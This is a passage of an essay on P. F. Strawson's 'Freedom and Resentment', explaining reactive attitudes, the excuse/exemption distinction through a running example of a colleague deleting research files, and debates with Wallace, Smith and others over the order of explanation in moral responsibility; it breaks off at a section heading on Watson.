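# Strawson's reversal: moral responsibility as membership of the moral community

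## Strawson's lecture and the attitudes it starts from

In *Freedom and Resentment*, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) explains moral responsibility by starting from the demands people make of one another and the pleas that cancel or suspend them. On one reading of his lecture, members of the moral community, those subject to these demands, are responsible agents unless something exempts them, and they need no further qualification such as a metaphysically free will.

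Strawson read the lecture to the British Academy on 9 May 1962. In it he took up the old question of whether people can be responsible for what they do if determinism is true. Determinism is the thesis that everything that happens, including human choices, follows from earlier causes. If a woman decides to lie to her brother, determinists hold that her character, her circumstances and the state of her brain made that decision the only one that could follow. Strawson said he did not know exactly what the thesis is. In 1995 he settled for the formula "Every event has a cause", which Benjamin De Mesel quotes in *Taking the Straight Path* (2022), a study of Strawson's later work on freedom.

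### Optimists and pessimists

Strawson sorts the disputants by what they think would follow if determinism were true. Pessimists think that moral obligation and responsibility would then apply to nobody, and that blame and punishment would be unjustified. Optimists think that determinism would not undermine these notions or practices. The optimists he mainly discusses justify blame and punishment by their useful effects. For example, people who expect to be blamed for lying lie less often, whether or not determinism is true. He also mentions moral sceptics, who think that the notions of guilt and responsibility are confused and apply to nobody, whether or not determinism is true.

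Strawson's labels "optimist" and "pessimist" can mislead. Paul Russell points out in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments* that the optimists are classical compatibilists, who think freedom and determinism are compatible, and the pessimists are libertarians, who believe that people are free and responsible and that determinism is therefore false. These libertarians are pessimistic only about what determinism would mean if it were true. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Pamela Hieronymi (2020) describes a pessimist who also thinks determinism is very likely true. Russell's description fits the lecture better, since the lecture closes with an attack on the "obscure and panicky metaphysics of libertarianism". But both kinds of pessimist accept that responsibility and determinism are incompatible, which is the claim Strawson is concerned with.

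Strawson presents the debate as an exchange between pessimists and optimists. Pessimists argue that just punishment implies guilt, guilt implies responsibility, responsibility implies freedom, and freedom implies that determinism is false. Optimists reply that blame requires only a modest kind of freedom, the absence of compulsion, insanity, inborn incapacity and the like. Ignorance, mistake and accident also count against blame, and optimists explain the whole list by saying that blaming people in these conditions does not usually improve behaviour.

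Pessimists grant that people often have this modest freedom and that determinism does not threaten it. But they object that someone who is justly punished must really deserve it, and they think desert requires something more, such as a genuinely free identification of the will with the act. Optimists can partly meet this demand. People often decide what to do, intend to do it, know what they are doing and act for the reasons they believe they have. All of this would still be true if determinism were true.

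The optimists' account has a gap. Pessimists can ask why freedom of this sort should justify blame at all, and the only answer so far is that blaming free people regulates conduct. Strawson has the pessimist object that this is "not even the right sort of basis" for the practices as people understand them, and he treats the objection as sound. Hieronymi explains why pessimists find the optimists' answer appalling. It replaces the question of whether someone deserves blame with the question of whether blaming in such circumstances generally leads to good outcomes, and so leaves out whether he was in fact responsible. Scolding may well stop a two-year-old from pulling the cat's tail, but this does not show that the child was to blame.

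Strawson fills the gap with the attitudes that people already have towards one another when they deal with each other as people, rather than with a further useful effect or a further kind of freedom. He claims that blame and punishment express those attitudes. If optimists acknowledge this, he thinks, pessimists get back what they rightly found missing and can give up the claim that determinism must be false.

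Commentators disagree somewhat about how much of the optimists' view survives. Michael Smith, in *Gary Watson*, an essay on another philosopher of responsibility, takes Strawson to reject both parties for the same reason: each looks for something outside the practice of holding people responsible that makes the practice correct. *Optimism About Moral Responsibility*, which tries to complete the optimists' story, holds that Strawson's stated complaint is only that the story leaves out these attitudes. This milder reading has good support. Strawson says near the end that the optimists' view is the right one once it is radically modified, and he allows that people may have good reason to drop a form of blame or punishment when their beliefs about its efficacy turn out to be false. But he does not make usefulness the foundation of the practice, and on that point Smith seems right.

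### Reactive attitudes and the moral demand

Strawson begins with the attitudes of people who are directly involved with each other, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness, love and hurt feelings. He calls these reactive attitudes. He starts with them rather than with blame and punishment, partly because people can blame or punish from a distance and partly because philosophers had already written a lot about blame and punishment. He wants to insist on the commonplace that people care very much about others' attitudes and intentions towards them.

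In Strawson's best-known example, someone treads on another person's hand. The pain may be just as sharp whether he does it by accident while trying to help, "in contemptuous disregard of my existence", or out of a wish to injure. But the injured person will generally feel a kind and degree of resentment at the contempt or malice that he will not feel at the accident. Gratitude works in the same way. Someone who receives a benefit will be grateful if the other person meant to help him out of good will, but will have no such reason for gratitude if the benefit was a by-product, perhaps even a regretted one, of some other plan.

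Philosophers call what differs between these cases the quality of will. "Will" here means the regard or disregard for others that an action expresses, not willpower or a special faculty of free choice. De Mesel commends a similar gloss by Michael McKenna, who speaks of the worth of a person's regard or concern for others. In many cases, only the quality of will matters. A deliberate snub does no damage apart from the attitude it shows, and much of kindness and good manners consists in little more than showing the right attitude.

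Resentment therefore involves a belief about the other person, and that belief can be wrong. Someone who learns that the person who stepped on his hand had slipped has reason to stop resenting him, although his hand hurts as much as before. Forgiveness, on Strawson's account, also concerns the attitude a person showed. Someone who asks for forgiveness admits that others might properly resent that attitude, and disowns it for the future. The person who forgives him accepts this and gives up the resentment.

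Strawson distinguishes three kinds of reactive attitude by a person's relation to the conduct. The personal ones, such as resentment and gratitude, belong to the people whom an action harms or benefits. A bystander who sees a stranger kick a beggar has no injury of his own to resent, but he can be indignant on the beggar's behalf. Strawson calls such indignation and disapproval vicarious, and he thinks they qualify as "moral" because people can feel them when their own interests are not at stake. He admits that "vicarious" is a little misleading, since people can also feel indignation on their own account. The third kind are a person's attitudes towards himself as the one who acts. They include feeling bound to do something, feeling guilt, compunction or remorse, and the more complicated case of shame.

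All three forms rest on the demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of good will or regard, or at least no indifference or active ill will. This becomes the moral demand when people make it on behalf of everyone (all men, "as we now think", Strawson adds) and accept that it binds them too. What satisfies the demand depends on the relationship. A friend who walks past in the street without a greeting may show disregard where a stranger would not.

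The demand Strawson has in mind need not be spoken. "The making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes", he writes. A man on a crowded train who would resent being shoved makes the demand on the people around him, even if he says nothing and nobody shoves him. Gary Watson, as De Mesel reports, distinguishes the demand for other people's good will from concern for it, and holds that a distinct stance of holding someone responsible appears only with the demand. For example, a person can be sorry that a neighbour dislikes him without thinking that the neighbour has done anything wrong.

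Strawson considers whether someone could have one form of these attitudes without the others. He imagines a person who resents injuries to himself and admits that others have claims on him, but feels nothing when a third party suffers. This person would see himself as the only one who has a claim on everybody's regard and the only one on whom everybody has a claim. Strawson calls this a kind of moral solipsism and doubts that it is more than a conceptual possibility. He thinks the three forms are more than logically linked, because they have common roots in human nature and in people's membership of human communities.

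### The objective attitude

Strawson contrasts all this with what he calls the objective attitude. Taking this attitude towards another person means seeing him as someone to manage, treat, cure or train, or perhaps simply to avoid. "Objective" here does not mean fair-minded or cold. The attitude can include fear, repulsion, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, anger, or the love that two adults feel for each other.

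Strawson says that if a person's attitude towards someone is wholly objective, he may fight him, talk to him and even negotiate with him, but he can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with him. Negotiation often involves arguments too, but one way to understand the distinction is that a negotiator can treat the other side's wishes as facts to work around, and choose his words for their effect. A quarrel, by contrast, involves a complaint that the other person ought to have behaved better, and reasoning involves offering him considerations to judge for himself.

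People tend to fall into the objective attitude towards a small child or someone in the grip of a delusion, but they can also take it towards ordinary adults. A man worn out by a difficult colleague may begin to study what sets him off, and an official may look at a whole population in terms of incentives. Strawson says people may do this out of curiosity, as a matter of policy, or to escape the strains of involvement. He thinks nobody can keep it up for long, or completely, with ordinary adults. The objective attitude is profoundly opposed to involvement, but the two do not entirely exclude each other. Parents of young children have to mix them, in proportions that change as the children grow.

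Some critics think Strawson puts too many attitudes on one side of this contrast. Russell reports the objection that love and friendship may be different emotions from resentment and indignation, so that a person who gave up the latter could still have warm relations with others. R. Jay Wallace, who develops Strawson's approach, narrows the class further by tying the reactive attitudes to breaches of obligation, which excludes gratitude. The objection matters a good deal for how bleak a life without resentment would be, but less for an account of responsibility, since resentment, indignation and guilt count as reactive attitudes in either version.

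The contrast also explains why the optimists' account shocks their opponents. Optimists describe blame and punishment in terms of policy, treatment and control, which is how people talk about someone towards whom they take the objective attitude. Strawson argues that these terms alone leave out part of what moral condemnation and responsibility are. In his view, indignation, unlike the objective attitude, still treats the offender as a member of the moral community, though one who has violated its demands.

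### Responsible agents and responsibility for an act

Calling somebody responsible can mean two things, and the claim about membership makes sense only if one keeps them apart. A person can be responsible for a particular act or omission. The entry on moral responsibility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) gives the example of a traffic accident, where one witness may deserve praise for pulling a child from a burning car and another may deserve blame for not using his phone to call for help. A person can also be a responsible agent, someone who is subject to the moral demand and answerable to it. He has this status even on days when he does nothing that calls for praise or blame.

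Strawson relies on this difference when he divides pleas into those that concern the injury and those that concern the agent. A man who says "I didn't see your hand there" asks not to be held responsible for the pain, but does not ask to be regarded as less than a fully responsible agent. Somebody who says that an attacker lives in a world of delusion is questioning whether the moral demand applies to the attacker in the usual way. Strawson allows that being a responsible agent is a matter of degree, and a growing child becomes one gradually.

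It is easy to confuse a responsible agent who is not to blame for an injury with someone who is not yet a responsible agent in the full sense. Smith's summary of Strawson, for instance, uses the single heading of "excuse" for both an adult whom others have misled about what he is doing and a child who does not understand what harm is. Resentment is out of place in both cases, so grouping them matters little if one only wants to know whether to resent the person, but it hides the fact that the adult is a responsible agent and the child is not yet fully one.

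In his 1995 reply to the philosopher Rajendra Prasad, which De Mesel discusses, Strawson lists what it takes to act freely and hence responsibly: no overwhelming compulsion, the material and mental resources to do otherwise, an opportunity to do so, knowledge of what one is doing, awareness of other possibilities, and a choice made in the light of one's beliefs and preferences. These are conditions on acting responsibly on a given occasion. Some of them also bear on whether someone is a responsible agent at all, and De Mesel links the mental resources in particular to the incapacities that exempt an agent. The condition of knowledge plainly does not. A woman who gives a guest food without knowing he is allergic to it fails that condition, but she is still a responsible agent.

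## Excuses and exemptions

The woman who gives her guest the wrong food can plead that she did not know. Strawson groups this plea with "He didn't mean to" and "He hadn't realized". He also includes "He couldn't help it" when it is supported by a claim such as "He was pushed", "He had to do it" or "They left him no alternative". These pleas differ in many ways, but all concern the injury, not the agent's standing in the moral community.

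Philosophers now call these pleas excuses. An injury makes it look as though the agent has flouted the demand for regard, and an excuse shows that he has not. Perhaps he did not know he was causing harm, lost his balance when somebody pushed him, or caused the harm reluctantly and for a good enough reason. His attitude may have been just what others demand. Strawson admits in a footnote that this may be too strong for some cases, where one can say only that the attitude was not one the demand forbids. For example, a man who grabs the nearest coat to smother a fire, without thinking of its owner, shows her neither particular good will nor disregard.

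Pleas in Strawson's second group, which philosophers call exemptions, concern the agent himself. Some cite a passing condition, for example that he "wasn't himself", was badly overstrained, or was acting on an idea a hypnotist had planted. Others cite something more lasting, for example that he is "only a child", has schizophrenia or a "systematically perverted" mind, or acted from compulsion. Someone who accepts an exemption suspends the demand on the agent, for a time or in general, and so no longer asks whether he met it.

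Strawson spends little time on the passing conditions. He finds "He wasn't himself" logically comic but takes it seriously, because people do not resent the man he is for what the man he is not did, or at least resent him less. The lasting conditions matter more to him. In these cases the circumstances were normal and the agent was himself, but he is "warped or deranged, neurotic or just a child".

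### One injury and several pleas

Suppose Ruth finds that her colleague Tom has deleted the only copy of a year of her research files. If he did it out of envy, she has good reason to resent him.

Tom may have an excuse. Perhaps the computer department told him that the folder was a duplicate. Perhaps someone pushed him as he reached for the mouse. Or perhaps a computer virus was spreading through the hospital where they both work, and he had to wipe the drive at once to save the patients' records. In that last case he destroyed the files on purpose, but reluctantly and for a good reason. Ruth may be as upset as before, but she no longer has grounds to think that Tom held her or her work in contempt.

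An excuse can also be partial. If Tom did not know what was in the folder because he couldn't be bothered to open it, his ignorance shows some indifference to Ruth. She may resent his carelessness, though she would be wrong to accuse him of malice.

Now suppose that Tom had not slept for three nights because his daughter was ill, and that he wiped the drive in a rage over a trivial remark. His friends say that he wasn't himself. Or suppose that a hypnotist had planted an instruction to delete the folder when the telephone rang. Tom might also have a more lasting condition, such as a delusion that the files contain orders to poison the staff, or a compulsion to delete any folder with an odd number in its name. The plea "He's only a child" would fit a case in which Tom's four-year-old son climbed on to the chair and pressed the keys.

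The table shows roughly what happens in each case on Strawson's account.

| Plea | Ruth's resentment | The demand for regard | The agent's standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: he acted from envy | In place | Flouted | Responsible agent |
| "He didn't know", "He was pushed", "He had to do it" | Out of place | Met, or at least not flouted | Responsible agent |
| "He wasn't himself", post-hypnotic suggestion | Weaker or out of place | Suspended for the occasion | Responsible agent at other times |
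| "He's only a child" | Largely out of place | In force only in part | Not yet a full responsible agent |
| Delusion, compulsion | Out of place | Suspended as far as the condition reaches | Exempt to that extent |

Ruth's resentment weakens or disappears whether Tom has a valid excuse or is exempt, so that change does not show which applies. Her other dealings with him are a better guide. If he has an excuse, she can still be grateful to him for spending the weekend trying to recover the files, and resent him on Monday for joking about what happened. If he is exempt because he is deep in a delusion about the staff, her gratitude and resentment tend to give way to working out how to get him help and keep him away from the computers.

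### Whether an excuse removes the wrong

R. Jay Wallace turned Strawson's classification into a theory in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). He thinks holding people responsible means holding them to moral obligations that one accepts. An excuse shows that the agent did not breach any of these obligations, so anyone who still blames him relies on a false belief.

Wallace holds that obligations govern choices, as Paulina Sliwa explains in *The Power of Excuses*. If Ruth objects that Tom did something he was obliged not to do because he destroyed her work, Wallace's answer is that morality forbids Tom to destroy a colleague's files by choice. If somebody pushed him, he did not act at all. If he deleted the folder by accident, he did not choose to destroy her work. If he wiped the drive because of the virus, he chose to lose the files rather than the patients' records, and no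 obligation rules out that choice.

Sliwa objects that in some of these cases the agent does not need an excuse. She imagines that a murderer drugs her, wraps her fingers around a gun and pulls the trigger. Sliwa has not killed anybody, so she has nothing to excuse. Someone who makes a permissible choice does not need an excuse either. If a villain threatens to kill her child unless she compliments his hideous sweater, she is justified in lying.

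Sliwa also thinks that people can have an excuse for an act that was wrong. A witness who gives in to police intimidation and helps convict an innocent man acts wrongly, but the pressure on her may excuse her. People also excuse those who are tired or stressed, even though they have the same obligations as everyone else and often act on purpose. On Sliwa's account, people can usually infer from a wrong act that the agent lacked a morally adequate intention at that moment, and an excuse blocks this inference. The agent remains responsible for the wrong, but others should respond to it differently.

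Erin Kelly's *What Is an Excuse* similarly separates wrongness from blame. She holds that an act can be wrong because nobody could justify it to the people it harms, even if the agent bore them no ill will. Excuses limit how far it is fair for others to blame him.

These objections count more against Wallace than against Strawson. Strawson says that an excused injury is compatible with the good will that people demand, and somebody can break an obligation without showing ill will. A man who misreads a timetable and leaves his friend waiting at the station has broken his promise, but he has not slighted his friend. But Strawson puts "It was the only way" in the same list as "He didn't know", although only the first is a claim that the agent did the right thing. Smith separates justifications from excuses when he restates Strawson's view, which seems an improvement. The frightened witness is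 a harder case for Strawson. She knew what her testimony would do to the innocent man, so she can hardly claim to have shown him the regard he could demand. At most she can say that she acted from fear and not from contempt for him.

### What the exemptions have in common

In his lecture, Strawson suggests at least three reasons why the demand for goodwill does not apply in the ordinary way to people who seem as different as a four-year-old, a man with delusions and someone who compulsively deletes files.

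One suggestion is that exempt agents are all, in Strawson's words, "psychologically abnormal" or "morally undeveloped". But these are two separate grounds, since it is normal for a child to be morally undeveloped. "Abnormal" must also mean more than "statistically rare" if it is to explain an exemption. A woman with an astonishing memory is psychologically unusual, but she is as answerable as anyone else for deleting a colleague's files.

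Strawson makes a better suggestion a few pages later, that people take the objective attitude towards the abnormal because they see them as "incapacitated in some or all respects for ordinary inter-personal relationships". His examples are someone whose picture of reality is pure fantasy, someone who acts out unconscious purposes, and someone who is "a moral idiot". Russell, in *Moral Sense and the Foundations of Responsibility* (2011), objects that Strawson switches between "abnormal" and "incapacitated", and insists that only incapacity can justify an exemption. That seems right, and incapacity also covers the child, who cannot yet take a full part in adult relationships.

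But it isn't clear how much an incapacity for ordinary relationships explains. Strawson says that being involved in such relationships "precisely is being exposed to the range of reactive attitudes". If so, it is nearly circular to say that resentment is out of place because someone is incapable of them. A real explanation would have to name a capacity that can be described without mentioning resentment, such as the ability to tell a colleague from an imaginary enemy.

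Strawson names one such capacity, moral sense, when he turns from resentment to indignation. He imagines an agent who is "wholly lacking, as we say, in moral sense", and explains moral sense as the capacity for attitudes towards one's own conduct, such as guilt, remorse and the feeling of being obliged. The idea is attractive because it seems pointless to make a demand on someone who cannot feel bound by it.

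However, not all of Strawson's cases involve an agent who lacks a moral sense. He introduces that agent with the words "or even, perhaps", after mentioning delusion and unconscious purposes. Tom may feel terrible guilt each time he compulsively deletes a folder, and a man with delusions may feel guilty about an earthquake he believes he caused. Both have a moral sense, but Strawson would still suspend the demand for at least part of what they do.

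Exempting people because they lack a moral sense also carries a danger. Robert H. Wallace (not the Wallace of the theory of excuses) recalls Gary Watson's objection that extreme evil would exempt an agent on Strawson's view. Suppose Tom has deleted files everywhere he has worked, enjoys his colleagues' distress and has never felt guilty. It would be strange if he escaped resentment by being worse than other spiteful people. One could reply that he is exempt only if he is unable to see why their distress counts against what he does, not if he sees it and doesn't care. This distinction may be hard to apply, and Strawson says little that would help.

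Strawson's remarks fit together best if incapacity is the general ground for exemption. Delusion, compulsion, immaturity and the lack of a moral sense are then different forms of incapacity, and "abnormal" only indicates a common source of it. But Strawson still needs to explain which capacities matter. Russell regards this gap as a major weakness of the lecture and credits R. Jay Wallace with an important attempt to fill it.

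### Reflective self-control

In R. Jay Wallace's theory, a responsible agent must have the powers of reflective self-control, which are the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to control his behaviour in light of them. Wallace bases this requirement on fairness, arguing that it would be unfair to hold small children or the insane responsible because they lack these powers.

Compulsive Tom can understand why he should not delete Ruth's files, but he cannot control himself accordingly. The Tom who believes that the files contain orders to poison the staff is harder to classify. He would have done a good thing if he were right, so his case resembles an ordinary mistake, which would excuse him. But if it were an ordinary mistake, he would correct it once Ruth opened the folder and showed him what was in it. Smith distinguishes someone who could have reached the truth but failed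 to from someone who lacks the capacity to reach it and is cut off from reality. If Tom is cut off in this way, he cannot apply moral reasons to the situation he is actually in.

Wallace's test does not require any emotion. One of his own examples is Mr Spock, the Vulcan officer in *Star Trek*, who as Wallace describes him has no human emotions and so cannot feel guilt or resentment, but who understands moral reasons and can act on them. Suppose Spock deletes Ruth's files because he calculates that the disk space is worth more than her research. He is responsible on Wallace's test, but he is exempt if a lack of moral sense exempts people and moral sense requires feelings like guilt. Strawson's other suggestions don't settle the case, because Spock is abnormal among humans but not on Vulcan, and he can be a reliable colleague although he cannot return anyone's love or anger.

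Russell considers this a problem for Wallace, because it would allow a whole planet of responsible agents, none of whom could hold anyone responsible. Such a planet may be odd, but it isn't obviously impossible. Ruth could tell Spock that he had no right to sacrifice her work without asking her. He could see the point, apologise and ask next time, and her complaint seems appropriate even if he feels no remorse. Strawson might agree. He counts "feeling bound or obliged" among the attitudes that make up a moral sense, so his answer would depend largely on whether Spock can feel bound to respect Ruth's work or can only conclude that he should.

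### Stress, addiction and manipulation

Strawson treats great strain as a reason to suspend the demand, while Sliwa counts stress among the excuses. Both views have some appeal in the case of Tom, who had gone three nights without sleep. Strawson explains that people normally deal with a man under normal stresses, so they feel differently towards him when he acts under abnormal ones. Tom's rage may therefore reveal less about his regard for Ruth than it would on an ordinary day, in which case the strain works much like an excuse. Ruth would probably also expect an apology once he has slept, which suggests that the demand applied to him all along, even if she makes allowances. But if the strain was so severe that he could no longer understand or control what he was doing, it looks more like a temporary exemption.

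Someone who says "It wasn't the real me" must also have some idea of which self is the real one. In *Psychiatric Disorder and the Reactive Attitudes*, Jonathan Glover considers the view that it lies in a person's higher-order desires (desires about other desires), such as an angry man's wish not to want revenge. It is unclear why this wish should be more truly his own than the desire for revenge. Harry Frankfurt suggests that a person sometimes just identifies decisively with one set of desires. Watson and Charles Taylor ask instead whether the desires a person acts on fit their deepest values. Glover finds this plausible, though he thinks it is hard to distinguish values from desires, or to say which of several conflicting values are deepest. In any case, a conflict with Tom's values would not be enough to clear him, because many people lose their temper against their better judgment and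 others reasonably resent them for it.

Post-hypnotic suggestion is easier to treat as an excuse. The hypnotist uses Tom much as someone who shoved him against the keyboard would. Ruth can learn nothing about Tom's attitude towards her from the deletion, and she has no reason to see him differently in the rest of their dealings.

Addiction raises the question of whether an agent could have held back. Suppose Tom is addicted and sells Ruth's laptop to buy heroin. Smith describes two people who know they have a decisive reason to avoid some harm but do not form the desire to avoid it. One has the capacity to form this desire and fails to use it, while the other lacks the capacity. People ordinarily excuse only the person who lacks it. In an early paper on weakness of will, Watson doubted that this difference is real, because he could find no psychological explanation of why someone would fail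 to use a capacity he has.

Smith replies that someone with an unused capacity, unlike someone who lacks it, would have succeeded in circumstances much like the actual ones if he had used his powers of attention and imagination as he does on other occasions. If Tom often resists by thinking of how he would have to face Ruth the next morning, and would have left the laptop alone if he had thought of it this time, he has a poor claim to exemption. He has a much better claim if nothing he could have called to mind would have made any difference.

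Tom may have the general power to control himself but no control over whether he uses it on a particular evening. Wallace thinks it is fair to hold him responsible as long as he has the general power, but Russell finds no convincing argument for this in Wallace.

An exemption for addiction might be partial, since Strawson speaks of incapacity "in some or all respects". Tom might be exempt from responsibility for taking the drug but still answerable for lying to Ruth about the laptop. An exemption can also end. Strawson's example is a psychoanalyst who suspends ordinary moral attitudes towards a patient while trying to make that suspension unnecessary. As the patient comes to act from conscious purposes, the analyst has less reason to suspend those attitudes.

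Manipulation can support either kind of plea. If an enemy of Ruth's tells Tom that the files are duplicates, Tom has an ordinary excuse. But when Strawson mentions a mind that someone has "systematically perverted", he seems to mean manipulation that changes what a person cares about or how he thinks. In Susan Wolf's example of this kind, a brutal dictator raises his son JoJo to share his values. Wolf uses the example to show that acting on desires one endorses may not be enough for responsibility.

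JoJo may be on good terms with his family and friends, and he may even feel guilty when he thinks he has been too merciful. He therefore seems capable of relationships and has a moral sense of a kind, but his upbringing still gives people a reason to hesitate before they resent him. On Wallace's test, JoJo's responsibility depends on whether he can still grasp why cruelty is wrong and act accordingly. He is exempt if his father has destroyed that ability, but if he has it and prefers his father's way of life, he is responsible for his cruelty, although people who know his history may find it hard to resent him wholeheartedly.

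## The usual order of explanation and Strawson's reversal

On Wallace's test, JoJo's responsibility depends on whether he can still grasp why cruelty is wrong and act accordingly. It is natural to think that facts like this make people responsible, and that to exempt someone is only to recognize that such a fact is missing. Many philosophers explain responsibility by first stating what must be true of an agent and his act for him to be responsible, and then treating each plea as a claim that one of these conditions fails.

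Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2012), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, give an account of this kind. On their view, someone is responsible for an outcome if and only if three conditions hold:

1. He is an agent of the right sort, who can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
2. His action was causally relevant to the outcome.
3. He had a reasonable opportunity to avoid the outcome.

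If Tom's four-year-old son pressed the keys, the condition of agency fails. If the drive had already broken down the night before, nothing Tom did was causally relevant to the loss of Ruth's files. If someone pushed him against the keyboard, he had no opportunity to avoid deleting them. Philosophers often list knowledge as a further condition. Ruth's resentment comes last in this explanation. She should resent Tom only if he is responsible, and whether he is responsible depends on him and what he did, not on how anyone reacts.

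Optimists and pessimists can both accept this order, but they disagree about what counts as an opportunity to avoid the outcome. An optimist may be satisfied if nobody forced Tom to press the key and he would have left the files alone had he decided to. A pessimist wants a choice that earlier causes did not settle. The usual order therefore doesn't imply that responsibility requires metaphysical freedom, but it makes such freedom easy to propose as another condition.

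### The demand comes first

Strawson starts instead with the demand for regard. Excuses leave this demand in place, but exemptions suspend it. On this account, a responsible agent is someone who is subject to the demand and to whom no exemption applies. Such an agent is to blame for a particular injury if he also has no excuse for it.

The words "on whom the demand lies" are needed to exclude things like a slate that falls off a roof. The slate is not deranged, hypnotised or a child, so none of Strawson's exemptions fits it, but nobody thinks it is a responsible agent. A further, disputed claim is that an agent who is under the demand and not exempt needs nothing else to qualify as responsible.

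The two orders of explanation can give the same verdict on every version of Tom's story. On the usual order, Ruth may demand regard from Tom because he is a responsible agent, whereas on Strawson's, calling Tom a responsible agent just means that Ruth and others may demand regard from him. The two orders differ over more than the burden of proof. Ruth will normally resent Tom without first checking that he is sane, but a defender of the usual order can say that she reasonably presumes he is. Courts likewise presume that defendants are sane, but this doesn't imply that sanity is just the absence of a successful insanity plea.

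Smith defends the usual order without requiring any freedom that determinism would rule out. On his account, someone who causes harm is responsible for it if he had a decisive reason not to cause it and caused it because he failed to use a capacity for self-control that he had. It is correct to hold him responsible if and only if he meets these conditions. Smith says that his conditions echo Strawson's, because an agent with a decisive reason against the act has no justification, and one who could have controlled himself has no excuse.

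But a list of conditions doesn't explain why freedom in this sense justifies blame, which is what Strawson's pessimist asks the optimist. One can ask Smith the same thing. If Tom had the capacity to control his envy and didn't use it, why should Ruth resent him instead of sending him on a course? Smith can reply that Tom is at fault, and that this makes blame correct. Strawson would probably want to know more, since he calls the intuition of fittingness that libertarians fall back on "a pitiful intellectualist trinket". His own answer is that people care very much whether others regard them with good will or contempt, and they respond to contempt with resentment. Smith could accept this as an account of why fault matters to people, while still insisting that Tom's fault comes before the resentment in the order of explanation.

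### Negative definitions before Strawson

Strawson was not the first to define freedom by what defeats it. The optimist in his paper calls freedom "nothing but the absence of certain conditions", then gives a more positive description that he says "comes to the same thing". Strawson cites a 1948 article by P. H. Nowell-Smith for the optimists' general view.

Two of Strawson's colleagues at Oxford had also worked from the negative side. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights* (1949), compared responsibility for an action to a contract. If one party makes an offer and the other accepts it, they have a valid contract unless there was fraud, duress, insanity or some other defence. Hart called concepts of this kind defeasible. He thought the requirement that the parties consent freely only sums up these defences and adds no further condition. He thought "He did it" works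 similarly, because it ascribes an action to someone and a plea such as accident can defeat the ascription. Hart later gave up the paper's main claims, though philosophers and lawyers still use the word "defeasible".

J. L. Austin, in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), approached freedom through the ways people act unfreely. On his view, to say that someone acted freely is to rule out one or more of these, and free actions have no single feature in common. He was interested in fine differences between excuses, such as the difference between mistake and accident. A man who shoots his neighbour's donkey because he took it for his own has shot it by mistake. If he aims at his own donkey and the neighbour's moves into the line of fire, he shoots the neighbour's by accident.

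Strawson adds a different account of why the pleas on such a list matter. Optimists explain their importance by the effects of blame. Suppose a hospital begins to reprimand everyone who deletes an important file, including people who could not have known what was in it, and the staff become more careful. On the optimists' explanation, "He didn't know" would then lose its force, but on Strawson's it would not, because someone who didn't know has shown no disregard for anyone. Ruth would still have no reason to resent Tom, even if the hospital had a reason to continue the policy.

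Strawson's explanation also changes how the list divides. His optimist separates limitations of freedom, such as insanity and compulsion by another person, from ignorance, mistake and accident. Strawson groups insanity with immaturity, and compulsion by another person with ignorance, since neither of the latter two suggests that the agent is outside the demand. The differences between excuses that interested Austin matter less for this purpose.

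### Three claims about priority

When philosophers say that Strawson reversed the usual order of explanation, they may mean that pleas come before conditions of responsibility, that holding responsible comes before being responsible, or that the practice comes before the concept. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another, though they are easy to confuse.

Putting pleas before conditions means claiming that people understand what control or knowledge contributes to responsibility by looking at what excuses and exempts. For example, the condition that Tom must have known what he was doing has no content beyond the cases in which "He didn't know" is a good plea. Strawson's optimist could accept this and still think that blame is only a way of regulating behaviour.

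The claim that holding someone responsible comes before being responsible is about why a given person is responsible. According to Stefaan Cuypers's formula, someone is responsible for an action "if, and only if, and because" it is or would be appropriate to take some reactive attitude towards him for it. The word "because" means that the appropriateness of the attitude explains the responsibility. Without that word, the formula would mean only that a person is responsible exactly when he is an appropriate target of attitudes such as resentment or gratitude, and most defenders of the usual order would agree. Cuypers contrasts the formula with a "ledger" view, on which a person is responsible because the action belongs to his moral record, regardless of which attitudes would be appropriate.

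As Smith reads him, R. Jay Wallace explains being responsible in terms of holding responsible. On this view, people with normal powers of self-control are responsible because it isn't unfair to hold them responsible. But Wallace explains exemptions by the powers that exempt people lack, so he does not explain the conditions of responsibility in terms of pleas.

On a cruder version of this claim, a community makes people responsible simply by holding them responsible. David Beglin (2018), in *Responsibility, Libertarians, and the “Facts as We Know Them”*, adopts Patrick Todd's distinction between the two versions. Todd objects that, on the cruder one, a community could make small children responsible just by resenting them.

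Finally, one can say that the practice comes before the concept. According to this claim about what "responsible" means, the idea of responsibility gets its sense from the demands, attitudes and pleas of everyday life, so nobody could grasp it first and then discover that people happen to resent those who are responsible. This does not by itself settle why Tom is responsible for a particular deletion, because the practice might give the word its meaning while facts about Tom determine whether it applies to him.

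Strawson's lecture most clearly supports the claim about the concept. He says that we must attend to the reactive attitudes to recover "a sense of what we mean, i.e. of all we mean" when we speak of desert, responsibility and guilt. The words "of all we mean" rule out any component, such as uncaused choice, that the practice does not contain. Strawson does not say here that each person's responsibility depends on how others react to that person.

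The lecture also gives some support to putting pleas before conditions, at least as a method. Strawson explains what a responsible agent is by describing two kinds of plea rather than by starting with a list of powers. But he explains the pleas in turn by the demand for regard and by incapacity. He also did not object in principle to listing positive conditions, and the list he gave in 1995 would fit the usual order.

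There is less support for putting holding responsible before being responsible. The most promising passage is about people with delusions or without moral sense. To the extent that others see an agent this way, Strawson writes, "he is not, to that extent, seen as a morally responsible agent". But this concerns how people see the agent, and they may be wrong. Elsewhere Strawson says that the objective attitude towards the abnormal is "a consequence of our viewing the agent as incapacitated", which puts a belief about the agent before the change of attitude. He also warns that resentment and related attitudes are "a prime realm of self-deception". If Ruth resents Tom because she wants someone to blame for her own failure to make a backup, her resentment doesn't make him responsible.

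So the lecture rules out the cruder version, in which actual reactions determine whether someone is responsible. It is compatible with a version based on appropriate reactions, such as Cuypers's formula, but does not clearly commit Strawson to one.

### Watson's two formulations

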